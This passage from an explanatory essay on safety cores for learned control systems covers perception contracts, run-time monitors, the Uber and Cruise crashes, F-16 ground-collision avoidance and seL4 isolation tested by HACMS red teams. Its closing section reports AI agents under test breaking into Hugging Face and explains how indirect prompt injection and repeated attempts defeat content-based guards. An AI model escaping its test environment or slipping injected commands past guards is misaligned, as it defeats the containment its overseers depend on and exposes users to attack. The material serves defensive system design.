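For some properties, the driving software stays in the core too. The safety layer brakes only for obstacles that the networks missed. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, a deer jumps in front of the car. Once the driving software has detected the deer, the safety layer releases the brakes, even if the car then hits it, because hitting the deer may be better than colliding with another vehicle and the safety layer can't compare the two outcomes. The theorem therefore covers only collisions with stationary obstacles that the networks missed. If the property is that the car will not hit any stationary obstacle, whatever the planner does, the planner is still trusted. A designer could remove it from the core by feeding the simple detector's obstacles straight into the switching rule, but the planner could then no longer choose the lesser collision.

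### Assuming a bound on the error

Some tasks need learned perception. A car that keeps to its lane has to find painted lines in a camera image. It is very hard to define a lane in terms of pixels, but much easier to state that the car must not leave it. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) starts from this requirement and works back to how accurate the network has to be.

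Later work named the result a perception contract. For each true state x, the contract M gives a set M(x) of estimates that the detector may produce. Let h(x, e) be the detector's estimate in state x under environmental conditions e, such as rain or low light. Let g(y) be the command that the controller gives when it receives the estimate y, and let R be the set of states that the system must stay in. The contract has to meet two conditions:

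- Conformance: h(x, e) ∈ M(x) for every x in R and every e in a stated range of conditions.
- Correctness: f(x, g(y)) ∈ R for every x in R and every y in M(x).

If the car is in R, conformance guarantees that the estimate is in M(x), and correctness then guarantees that the next state is also in R. A car that starts in R therefore never leaves it. In the braking example, the contract allows any reading up to 2 m above the true gap, and raising the threshold to 25.3 m makes the correctness condition hold.

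Correctness depends on the controller and the model of the physical system, which engineers can analyse, whereas conformance depends on the network and on everything that might appear in front of the camera. Hsieh and colleagues used simulated data to find where the network's estimates tend to lie, and made the permitted set around them as large as safety allowed. To establish correctness, they used program-analysis tools to confirm that the system is safe for every estimate in the set. To assess conformance, they measured how often the network's estimates fell inside it. For a lane-keeping vehicle and a robot that drives between rows of corn, the match was over 90% in some conditions and poor in others. The proof therefore applies to a detector that keeps the contract, and the evidence that the actual detector does so is statistical.

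A contract starts from the true state, which a moving car does not know. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, therefore turned it around. For each reading y, they consider the set of all true states that could have produced it,

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

and have the controller act as if the car were in the most dangerous of them. Under the 2 m contract, a reading of 24 m could come from a gap as short as 22 m, so the controller acts on 22 m. This does the same job as the added margin, but it also works when the car has to allow for errors in its heading and its position in the lane at the same time.

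Miao and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car following another vehicle along a lane, in 54 scenarios that combined three stretches of road, three controllers and six kinds of weather. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception. When it relied on two standard neural networks to detect vehicles and lanes, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear skies, and in the other 45 it hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and added only 2.8% to the journey time on average.

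In the remaining 12, the researchers found from their logs that the true state had fallen outside the predicted set, so conformance had failed. They had trained another neural network on about 5,000 simulated examples to predict the sets. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the theorem requires it to do so every time. A single breach often does no harm, as the 33 successes suggest, and the harm also depends on the controller. Of the three controllers, which all used the same perception, one accounted for nine of the 12 failures and another for none. Even so, this design puts a learned component, the network that predicts the sets, in the trusted core.

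Obstacles that the detector misses are still a problem. A contract can forbid misses within a certain distance, but then any such miss breaches the contract and the proof no longer applies. If the contract permits misses, there could be a lorry on the road when the detector reports nothing, so assuming the worst would mean braking at every empty reading.

Researchers have tried to specify more precisely when a contract holds. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) identifies the states and environmental conditions under which an aircraft can land safely by camera and a drone can fly through a series of gates. Its method can also find conditions that may break the guarantee, such as a sun low on the horizon. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) replaces measurement with proof for one kind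 of uncertainty. It describes mathematically how an image changes with the system's state and uses this to calculate limits on where the system can go. The proof relies on that description instead of test data, so it covers geometric changes in the view but not, for instance, mud on the lens.

A perception contract that holds in one environment may fail in another. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) note that nobody had studied such contracts, or similar models of vision, under visual conditions different from those they were built for. They propose a guarantee that weakens as its assumptions become doubtful. From data collected in one environment, they build a model that gives a range for each probability, and calculate β, the worst-case chance that the system fails. They then collect data in the new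 environment and estimate the probability, 1 − γ, that the system's behaviour there falls within those ranges. This lets them claim, with confidence 1 − γ, that the system is safe with probability at least 1 − β. If the new environment is very different, the confidence drops, and engineers can see this before relying on the guarantee.

### Checking whether conditions are familiar

A system can also check at run time whether its detector is still in conditions it was trained for. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a demonstration by the avionics company Collins Aerospace in which a neural network steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line from camera images, and one monitor checks whether the current images resemble the network's training data.

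Three other monitors estimate the distance from the centre line by conventional means. The preferred one adds up GPS velocity measurements, and another finds the line in camera images by looking for edges and patterns. If neither is available, the third calculates the position from measured accelerations. This is useful only for a short time, because an error of 0.02 m/s² would put the position off by 1 m after ten seconds and 4 m after twenty. A selector picks the estimate with the highest confidence, and another program commands the aircraft to continue normally, slow down or halt. Engineers generated both programs from formal specifications, together with proofs that they are correct.

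To test the design, the team deliberately trained the network badly. They trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, then trained it only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. The monitors intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer shows individual runs and gives no failure rates, so the results show how the system works but not how reliable it is.

The check for unfamiliar images has a limited role in this design, which is to help decide whether the aircraft can recover from an order to slow down or halt. If it wrongly classifies the afternoon light as familiar, the aircraft may speed up again, but the three position monitors keep running. The guarantee that the aircraft stays on the runway depends on those monitors, their sensors and their error estimates. If the conventional vision monitor shares a camera with the network, glare could affect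 both.

In a car without a second detector, the monitor would rely on the learned detector whenever the familiarity check accepted the conditions, so both the check and the detector would be in the core. The check still would not catch an obstacle that the detector misses on an ordinary sunny day, because those conditions are familiar. The check may also be a learned component with its own errors.

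Cofer asked whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing they largely can, because the property concerns the aircraft's own position relative to the runway, whose location is in a database. A car's monitor has to detect a pedestrian who is about to step into the road, because no database contains her position.

### Perception in deployed cars

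Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) describes a large learned system that the company calls its foundation model. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data, and another interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do, generates trajectories for the car, and produces "signals for trajectory validation". The cars run smaller models with the same structure, and a separate onboard validation layer checks the trajectories.

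Waymo's second account, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), calls the validation layer independent and describes it as "a separate, AI-based safety system" that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws.

Both accounts can be true. A separate program can apply its own rules and still rely on the shared model to detect obstacles. In that case, neither the proposed trajectory nor the check accounts for a pedestrian the model misses, and the model's perception is in the trusted core. If the layer has its own detector, the model's perception may be outside the core for some properties. Waymo does not disclose whether the layer has its own detector, how it uses the decoder's signals, which of its checks depend on learned models, or how often it misses an obstacle.

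The company argues that a model that turns camera images directly into steering commands is hard to understand, whereas its own model also produces explicit objects and road features that a check can use. It also argues for combining several types of sensor, because lidar measures shape, cameras capture signs and traffic lights, and radar works in heavy rain and fog. The combination has an advantage over a simple lidar channel, which loses most of its range in fog. But the validation layer gets that advantage only if it shares the combined perception or has an equivalent of its own. If it shares the perception, it will also miss whatever the perception misses.

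Waymo also reports that its cars have fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is strong evidence about the cars' safety, but it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes, because a good planner avoids most collisions without it. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard software, says that pure end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data into driving commands, did not meet Waymo's safety bar. Axios points out that a standard based on long experience and many sensors also favours Waymo over newer competitors.

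NVIDIA's software for carmakers includes two complete systems side by side. On its DRIVE AV product page, NVIDIA describes a "safety-certified perception and planning stack" next to an end-to-end system that runs Alpamayo, a model that reasons about what it sees before choosing an action. According to a diagram in the product brief for Halos, NVIDIA's safety system, safety guardrails check the end-to-end model's plan, and the car carries out either that plan or a fallback plan from the modular system, which has its own perception, prediction and planning (NVIDIA, 2025). This arrangement closely resembles simplex, with a second set of perception software as well as a second controller.

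NVIDIA argues that the end-to-end model can handle rare situations while the second system keeps the car within predictable limits. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Kani calls the second system classical and says it provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. In June 2026, NVIDIA described its guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions that engineers have analysed and designed to behave within defined bounds, and included perception among these functions.

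A "classical" fallback system can still include learned components. In its 2025 safety report, NVIDIA says that its modular perception software combines deep learning with traditional signal processing and runs more than 20 neural networks at once. If the fallback system uses this software, those networks are in the trusted core. They may well miss different obstacles from the end-to-end model, but that has to be measured. The report says perception failures must be rare enough that the car "rarely fails to detect a pedestrian in its path", but it gives no bound on misses.

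NVIDIA's published certificates for its operating system and development processes are evidence about how the software runs and how engineers produced it. The company's more recent *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* says that NVIDIA pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks", but does not specify which sensors or detectors these checks use. Neither NVIDIA nor Waymo discloses in these accounts how often the checker also misses an obstacle that the driving model has missed.

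## What the core does when it takes over

The third premise of the argument is that, once the monitor detects a hazard, the core can intervene in time with an action that preserves the property. For the parked lorry, that action is to brake. In the proof, the car is safe once it has stopped, but on a real road another driver may hit it. Investigators have documented two crashes in which a self-driving car's emergency response failed, once because the car did not brake in time and once because it moved when it should have stayed still. A US Air Force takeover system has a much better record, but it takes over from a human pilot rather than a learned controller.

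### Safe states and minimal risk conditions

A safe state is one in which the system can remain without breaking the property. The fallback controller needs to aim for one, because a manoeuvre that avoids one hazard may lead to another. Carmakers and regulators more often speak of a minimal risk condition, which is a weaker idea. An Arizona order, quoted in the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes it as a low-risk mode in which a driverless car "achieves a reasonably safe state", such as a complete stop, after its driving system fails. SAE J3016, the industry document that defines the term, specifies only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The remaining risk does not have to be the lowest available, as Koopman points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi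 Crash* (2024).

How much risk remains depends on where the car stops. A stopped car may be a nuisance on a quiet street, but in a motorway lane another car may hit it from behind at full speed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, examined cases in which Cruise robotaxis had become stuck. It concluded that the risk depended heavily on the car's location, and found no crash or injury in those cases (NHTSA, 2024). Stopping can still violate other properties, such as not blocking traffic. During power cuts in San Francisco in December 2025, robotaxis halted in traffic and caused gridlock, according to IBTimes UK's *Why Did Waymo Recall 3,800 Robotaxis*.

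Designers therefore provide several fallbacks. An investigation report released by Cruise (2024) lists the ones for its cars. After a moderate malfunction, the car pulls over. If it loses part of its main driving system, it slows gradually while avoiding places such as junctions. If it loses the whole system, it stops quickly in its lane.

With several fallbacks, the core also has to choose among them. Each fallback controller βᵢ has its own recoverable set Rᵢ, and the choice is safe only if the car's true state is in that set. The core has only a reading y, which could have come from any state in M⁻¹(y), so it needs a fallback for which

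M⁻¹(y) ⊆ Rᵢ

Sometimes no single fallback is safe in every state consistent with the core's measurements, even though each of those states has a fallback that would work. If the core can't tell whether a lorry is close behind or a wall is close ahead, neither hard braking nor gentle braking is safe in both cases. An aircraft also can't stop in midair, so its fallback has to end in controlled flight.

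### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo struck and killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car with an experimental driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | What the system classified her as | Where it expected her to go |
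|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or nowhere |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

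The sensors had detected her in good time. But whenever the system changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of her earlier positions, so it never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

With 1.5 seconds left, the system planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and it detected an emergency, which its designers had defined as a situation requiring braking harder than 7 m/s² or deceleration that built up faster than 5 m/s³. It was designed to then hold back from braking for one second while it checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator took over. Uber told the investigators that it had added the delay because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently.

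After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow down gradually and sound an alarm. The operator, whose phone was streaming a television programme, looked up about a second before impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and she turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

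The limits on braking mattered as well as the delay. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 19.3 m/s and was a little over 20 m from the point of impact. In police tests, the car's full braking was about 9 m/s², enough to stop it in about 21 m if the brakes acted instantly. At the system's limit of 7 m/s², it needed 27 m. The car was at the edge of the recoverable set for its own brakes and already outside the set for the fallback Uber had given it. The limit on how fast braking could build up was even more restrictive. On a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car would have hit the pedestrian at more than 30 mph even if it had started braking at once within that limit.

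The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which used separate sensors and could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had it switch off whenever the experimental system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and because the brake unit had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. This removed an independent check, and Uber then weakened its replacement to limit false alarms.

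Volvo later simulated what its system would have done. Across 20 variations in how the woman walked, the system would have started braking about 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided the collision in 17, mostly because slowing the car would have given her time to get clear. In the other three, the impact speed fell below 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so 17 out of 20 is probably too high. A British research centre repeated the scenario on a test track with a real Volvo and a moving dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

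With both automatic checks disabled or delayed, the operator was in the trusted core. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to watch the road, and also faulted Uber for inadequate oversight and for expecting one person to stay alert. It cited research showing that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as those failures become rarer. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond. But the one-second delay would not have helped an operator who relied on the car to recognise the danger first. The delay came without a warning, and drivers take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, according to the technical annex to the Cruise report.

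Uber later moved its radars to another frequency, kept the Volvo's braking active and removed the delay. Uber's own system now braked even when it could only reduce the force of a crash, and the braking could build up four times as fast. With that change alone and no delay, the rough calculation gives an impact at about 24 mph. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph instead of 45, so the result is weak evidence about false alarms on faster roads.

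### The Cruise accident in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her, stopped with her underneath, then set off again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering consultancy Exponent wrote a technical annex to the firm's report.

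The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it hit the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and moved off again 0.05 seconds later, too soon for anyone to intervene. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, when the car was already pulling over.

Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a serious collision and to pull out of traffic into the outermost lane after a less serious one. To tell them apart, the car estimated where it had been hit, using the positions of nearby objects just before the impact. The woman was lying so close to the car that its bodywork hid all of her from the lidar except her raised leg, which was bent towards the neighbouring lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over.

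A second error then caused the car to act on that choice. The car was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere to go, but its map had the edge of the lane in the wrong place. It reached 7.7 mph before a much cruder check stopped it. Her legs were obstructing one of the rear wheels, so that wheel turned at a different rate from the others, and the car treated the difference as a malfunction. Koopman notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet.

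Exponent found no failed hardware and no software fault that could have contributed. A sensing error selected the wrong manoeuvre, and the fallback controller carried out the pull-over as instructed. The collision software lacked the woman's position. Misclassification was not the cause in this case, because the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as if it were a person. How far learned components contributed to the sensing error is not public, because the annex is heavily redacted, as Stanford CIS (2024) observes.

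After the collision, M⁻¹(y) included both the case of a person beside the car and the case of a person under it. Pulling over was outside the recoverable set if the person was underneath, while staying put was acceptable in either case. Koopman likewise concludes that a car should not move after a collision until it has established where every pedestrian is, including anyone under the car. He argues that the Cruise car should at least have waited briefly for the remote staff. He suggests that it moved so soon because Cruise had faced intense public criticism over stranded cars that blocked traffic.

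Cruise, which has since closed, recalled 950 vehicles the following month. According to NHTSA (2025), the company said its new software would have kept the car where it was.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground, for example after losing consciousness in a hard turn. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes three quarters of F-16 fatalities to flying into terrain. A former F-16 pilot recalls on the military news site SOFREP that an older system's warnings to pull up usually came late and were sometimes false. An unconscious pilot also can't respond to a warning. Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues (2011), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, argued that substantially reducing accidents would require a system that flies the aircraft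 out of danger itself and then returns control.

The Air Force began fielding a collision-avoidance system on the F-16 in 2014. The system predicts the aircraft's path from its position and velocity and compares the path with a stored terrain map (Doby, 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*). According to Air Combat Command, it first prompts the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the aircraft upright and climbs at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

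Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives the system's three requirements in order of priority:

1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. Do not interfere. The pilot must be able to fly low, attack targets on the ground and fly in close formation without the system taking over.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

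It may seem odd that preventing collisions comes last. But the pilot is usually competent and often flies close to the ground on purpose, so a system that took over early would do so constantly. The second requirement therefore forces it to wait almost until the recovery would no longer work. That height follows from a calculation much like the braking distance. If the aircraft is diving at speed v and angle θ, rolling upright takes a time t, and the pull-up is at n times gravity, the system must act while the height above flat ground is still greater than

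vt sin θ + v²(1 − cos θ)/((n − 1)g)

The height needed to recover is the height lost while rolling plus the height lost while the aircraft follows a curve of radius v²/((n − 1)g) from the dive to level flight, where v is its speed and n is the load factor. At 200 m/s in a 30° dive, with one second to roll and a 5 g pull-up, the aircraft needs 100 + 137, or about 237 m. A real system must add a margin for errors in its map and position. Acting three seconds earlier would raise the takeover height to about 537 m, which would rule out much of the low flying that pilots' missions require.

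Uber and the Air Force both delayed their systems' interventions to avoid needless ones. The F-16 waits until just before its recovery manoeuvre would fail, then performs it in full. Uber's car waited for a second after its permitted braking was no longer enough. The Cruise car broke the first requirement because its intervention caused the harm.

The laboratory credits the F-16 system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, and estimates that it can prevent 98% of fatal flights into terrain. These figures don't include how often it pulled up unnecessarily. The task also suits a small core unusually well, because the ground is fixed and can be mapped in advance. Other aircraft move, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a separate system for avoiding them.

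### The cost of false alarms

A monitor checks for danger far more often than danger occurs, so even a very low error rate can produce many false alarms. A car monitor that makes a decision every 0.2 seconds makes 18,000 an hour. If it wrongly brakes once in 100,000 decisions, the car brakes needlessly about every five and a half hours. If the planner makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 hours, the monitor intervenes needlessly 180 times for every time it is needed.

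Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm each error does. Let p be the probability that a detected hazard is real, C_m the cost of missing a real one, and C_f the cost of a needless intervention. Intervening is worthwhile if pC_m > (1 − p)C_f, that is, if

p > C_f/(C_f + C_m)

If a missed hazard is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking, the car should brake whenever the probability of a hazard is above about 0.1%, and 180 false alarms for each real one are acceptable. With another car close behind, needless braking may itself cause a crash, so C_f rises and the monitor needs stronger evidence. The same formula explains why the F-16 system waits so long to act, since an unexpected 5 g climb out of a close formation could be disastrous.

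The core can get stronger evidence by waiting for a second reading. This takes 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 15 m/s travels 3 m. If errors in successive readings were independent, requiring two alarms in a row would make the car's false alarms 100,000 times rarer. In practice, a cloud of steam that looks solid in one reading will probably look solid in the next, so the gain is much smaller. Uber's car travelled about 19 m during its one-second check, nearly all the distance it had left.

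Needless braking does injure people. NHTSA analysed 7,632 occasions on which Cruise's cars braked hard, selected by deceleration whether or not the braking was justified. It found that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes involving hard braking, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other road user outside a car. In August 2024 Cruise recalled the software on its whole US fleet. It listed several causes of unexpected braking, including wrong predictions of what a vehicle close behind would do and responses to nonexistent risks ahead.

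The recent recalls at Waymo concern the opposite error, a response that was too weak or ended too soon. In one defect, the cars should have stopped for a school bus until the hazard had passed, but they slowed or stopped and then drove on. Waymo changed the software on 17 November 2025, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month after Waymo said it had made the change, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

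On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed down but drove into the water on a flooded road (Transport Topics, 2026). Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road*, 2026). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect is that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" after it detects a lane that may be too deeply flooded to cross. Detection had worked, but the response was a compromise between stopping and carrying on. Slowing down is often sensible when a hazard is uncertain, because it gives the sensors more time, but the car has to stop before it reaches the water.

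In July 2026 Waymo recalled its software again because cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) reports at least 13 incidents. In some circumstances the car did not recognise the zone, but NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) also cites "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". A rule that protects the car from one danger can steer it into another, so the rules need a correct order of priority. The defect descriptions cover the whole car's behaviour, so they do not establish whether the planner, the validation layer or both were at fault.

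While it worked on a permanent fix for the flooding problem, Waymo limited its cars' access to faster roads where flash floods might occur. This keeps the cars out of places where the fallback might not work, without improving the fallback itself. The proof for the lorry similarly requires the drive to begin in a recoverable state.

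## Making sure no action bypasses the core

A fallback manoeuvre only helps if the core's command reaches the brakes and no other command overrides it. The first premise of the argument is that every consequential action passes through the core. Suppose a car's planner and monitor are two programs on the same computer. If the planner can overwrite the monitor's braking threshold, the monitor will still check every command, but against the wrong number. If the planner can send commands straight to the motor, the monitor's decisions have no effect.

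Isolation stops the untrusted part from altering the core, including its threshold, and from taking the processor time and memory the core needs. Mediation sends every consequential action through the core, so the untrusted part cannot command the motor directly.

Engineers can check whether an action can bypass the core by drawing a diagram with a box for each component and an arrow for each channel between them. They delete the core's boxes and look for a remaining path from the learned component to the brakes, the steering or the motor. If they find one, an action can bypass the core. The result applies to the real system only if the diagram shows every channel. The operating system's kernel, which controls every program's access to memory and devices, is usually responsible for blocking channels that aren't in the diagram.

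### A kernel that enforces the diagram

seL4 is a kernel of about 10,000 lines of C. A program running on it can refer to anything outside itself, such as a device or another program's memory, only through a capability, which combines a reference with a set of access rights. The kernel stores the capabilities, so programs cannot forge them. A planner without a capability for the motor has no way to address it.

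*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes two theorems about seL4 that bear on the first premise. Authority confinement means that no component ever gains more authority than a fixed access policy allows. Integrity means that no component can modify data unless the policy lets it. If component i takes a step that changes the system's state from s to s′, then

s′(o) = s(o) for every item o that the policy does not let i write

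The planner therefore cannot change the monitor's threshold, whatever code it runs. Authority confinement also prevents it from acquiring the missing permission later.

According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the seL4 team spent about two person-years designing and writing the kernel and eleven more proving it correct. The proof is about 480,000 lines long. Few organisations could produce such a proof for an entire driving system.

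Each system's designers still have to write its access policy, and a mistake there can open a channel that the diagram doesn't show. A running system may contain tens of thousands of capabilities and other kernel objects. Engineers can use a set of tools called CAmkES to describe the system as components and connections. The tools generate the detailed configuration and a proof that it permits the same connections as the description.

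### The attacks on the Little Bird

The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), tested this kind of isolation on real aircraft. It first gave a red team of professional attackers six weeks with each vehicle, its documentation and its source code. The team took over a small quadcopter in flight and commanded it to ignore its operator. The other aircraft was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the red team compromised it within an hour. The attackers then easily reached its flight-control computer, according to DARPA's *HACMS*.

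In the redesigned aircraft, a flight computer flew the vehicle, and a mission computer communicated with the ground and ran the camera. The engineers put seL4 on the mission computer and confined the camera software and an unverified Linux system to one partition. On the quadcopter, a single trusted component checked that messages from the ground were genuine. Only that component had a channel towards the flight computer, so every path from the camera software to the controls went through it. Boeing configured the helicopter in a similar way.

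The red team then received administrator access to the Linux partition, as if an earlier attack had succeeded, and could run any code there. Fisher and colleagues report that after six weeks the team had found no way to break out of the partition or disrupt either aircraft's operation. A full-scale attack from inside the quadcopter during a flight destroyed the camera application but did not affect the flight functions.

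In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission in Arizona while under attack, with a safety pilot aboard. Hostile camera software tried to divert it into airspace designated as forbidden for the test. A virus on a USB device tried to spread from the data logger to the rest of the mission software. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course and the pilot never touched the controls.

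Anderson's objection to break-in tests applies less here, because a proof already covers the kernel's isolation and the test was mainly a search for faults in the proof's assumptions. However, the attackers had no physical access, and the programme assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Cofer and colleagues also assumed that an authorised user may give any command, including one that crashes the aircraft. Anyone who steals that user's identity can do the same, so the trusted core includes the credentials and the people who hold them.

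The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without such a proof. The team accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. VxWorks still had to work for the helicopter to stay in the air, so it was trusted for safe flight.

A self-driving car poses a harder problem than the camera did. The camera software didn't need to affect the flight, so the engineers could leave out any channel that would let it do so. A learned planner has to steer the car, so it needs one. Isolation doesn't filter out bad steering commands, so the system also has to check what the planner sends. In its last phase, HACMS added such a check, a geofence that overrides other commands to keep the aircraft inside a set area. The engineers proved the helicopter's geofence correct and relied on seL4 to protect it from tampering.

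Others have since combined the same parts. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran autonomy software in a virtual machine on seL4 and connected it to a simulated aircraft. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) adds seL4 and runtime monitors to existing drones.

### Shared processors, memory and time

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* explains that the integrity theorem depends on the processor behaving as the formal model predicts and on the kernel's lowest-level code correctly managing the caches (small, fast memories for recently used data). Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor. Such a device could overwrite the kernel, so engineers have to verify its driver or use hardware that restricts where it can write.

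The monitor also has to run on time, because a planner that delays it can cause a crash without altering the monitor's code or data. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 15 m/s needed a gap of more than 23.3 m because its monitor made a decision every 0.2 s. Suppose the gap is 23.4 m and the monitor lets the planner continue. The planner then overloads the computer, and the monitor's next decision comes 0.3 s late. If the car accelerates fully for the 0.5 s between decisions, it will be 15.5 m from the obstacle and travelling at 16.5 m/s. Even with full braking from then on, it will hit the obstacle at about 9 m/s.

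A planner can cause this delay without exceeding its permissions. Programs on a multicore chip often share a cache and the connection to main memory, so one program can slow the others by using these heavily. *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore* (2019) treats this as an attack. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 whitepaper*, the kernel's operations have a known maximum duration if engineers configure it appropriately, but that bound doesn't cover a monitor waiting for memory.

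One version of seL4 also isolates programs from each other in time. That version was still being verified in January 2025, according to *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025). The seL4 Foundation acknowledges in *seL4 Proofs* that multicore configurations without a proof have had defects.

Designers can avoid much of this by giving the core its own hardware. *S3A* (2012) describes a simplex system that runs its monitor and fallback controller on a separate programmable chip, where malware in the main controller cannot take their processor time. The monitor and fallback controller still need working sensors and a connection to the actuators. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) uses software containers to protect a drone's simplex system from the same kind of overload.

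Timing can leak secrets even when nothing runs late. A program's memory accesses change what is in the cache, and another program can time its own accesses to find out which memory the first one used. seL4's confidentiality proof does not cover these timing channels. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) describes work towards verifying a defence against them.

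### Why the model cannot enforce the policy

A language-model agent acts through tools, which are ordinary programs that send an email, run a command or make a payment. Mediation means checking every tool call before it runs, and isolation means that the agent can affect nothing except through those calls. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR investigated the incident. It is evidence that the isolation of a test environment is one of the trusted parts of the system.

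The easiest check to build is an instruction to the model, such as "Never pay an account that the user has not approved." But an agent has to read emails and web pages that strangers wrote, and some of these contain instructions meant for the agent. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue that no amount of training can guarantee that a model resists prompt injection. The model receives its developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, but they are text too, and an attacker can imitate them. The model therefore has to infer a passage's source from its content, which the attacker controls. Other systems keep this kind of information outside the data. For example, a processor checks a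 region's permissions to determine whether it can run the bytes there as instructions.

Bhattarai and Vu state as a theorem that if a system separates commands from data by content alone, an attacker can write text that has a non-zero probability of making the model treat data as a command. They only sketch a proof, and the probability may be tiny, but attackers choose their text and can try repeatedly. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, an attacker who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of getting at least one past it. A second model used as a guard has the same weakness if it reads the same text.

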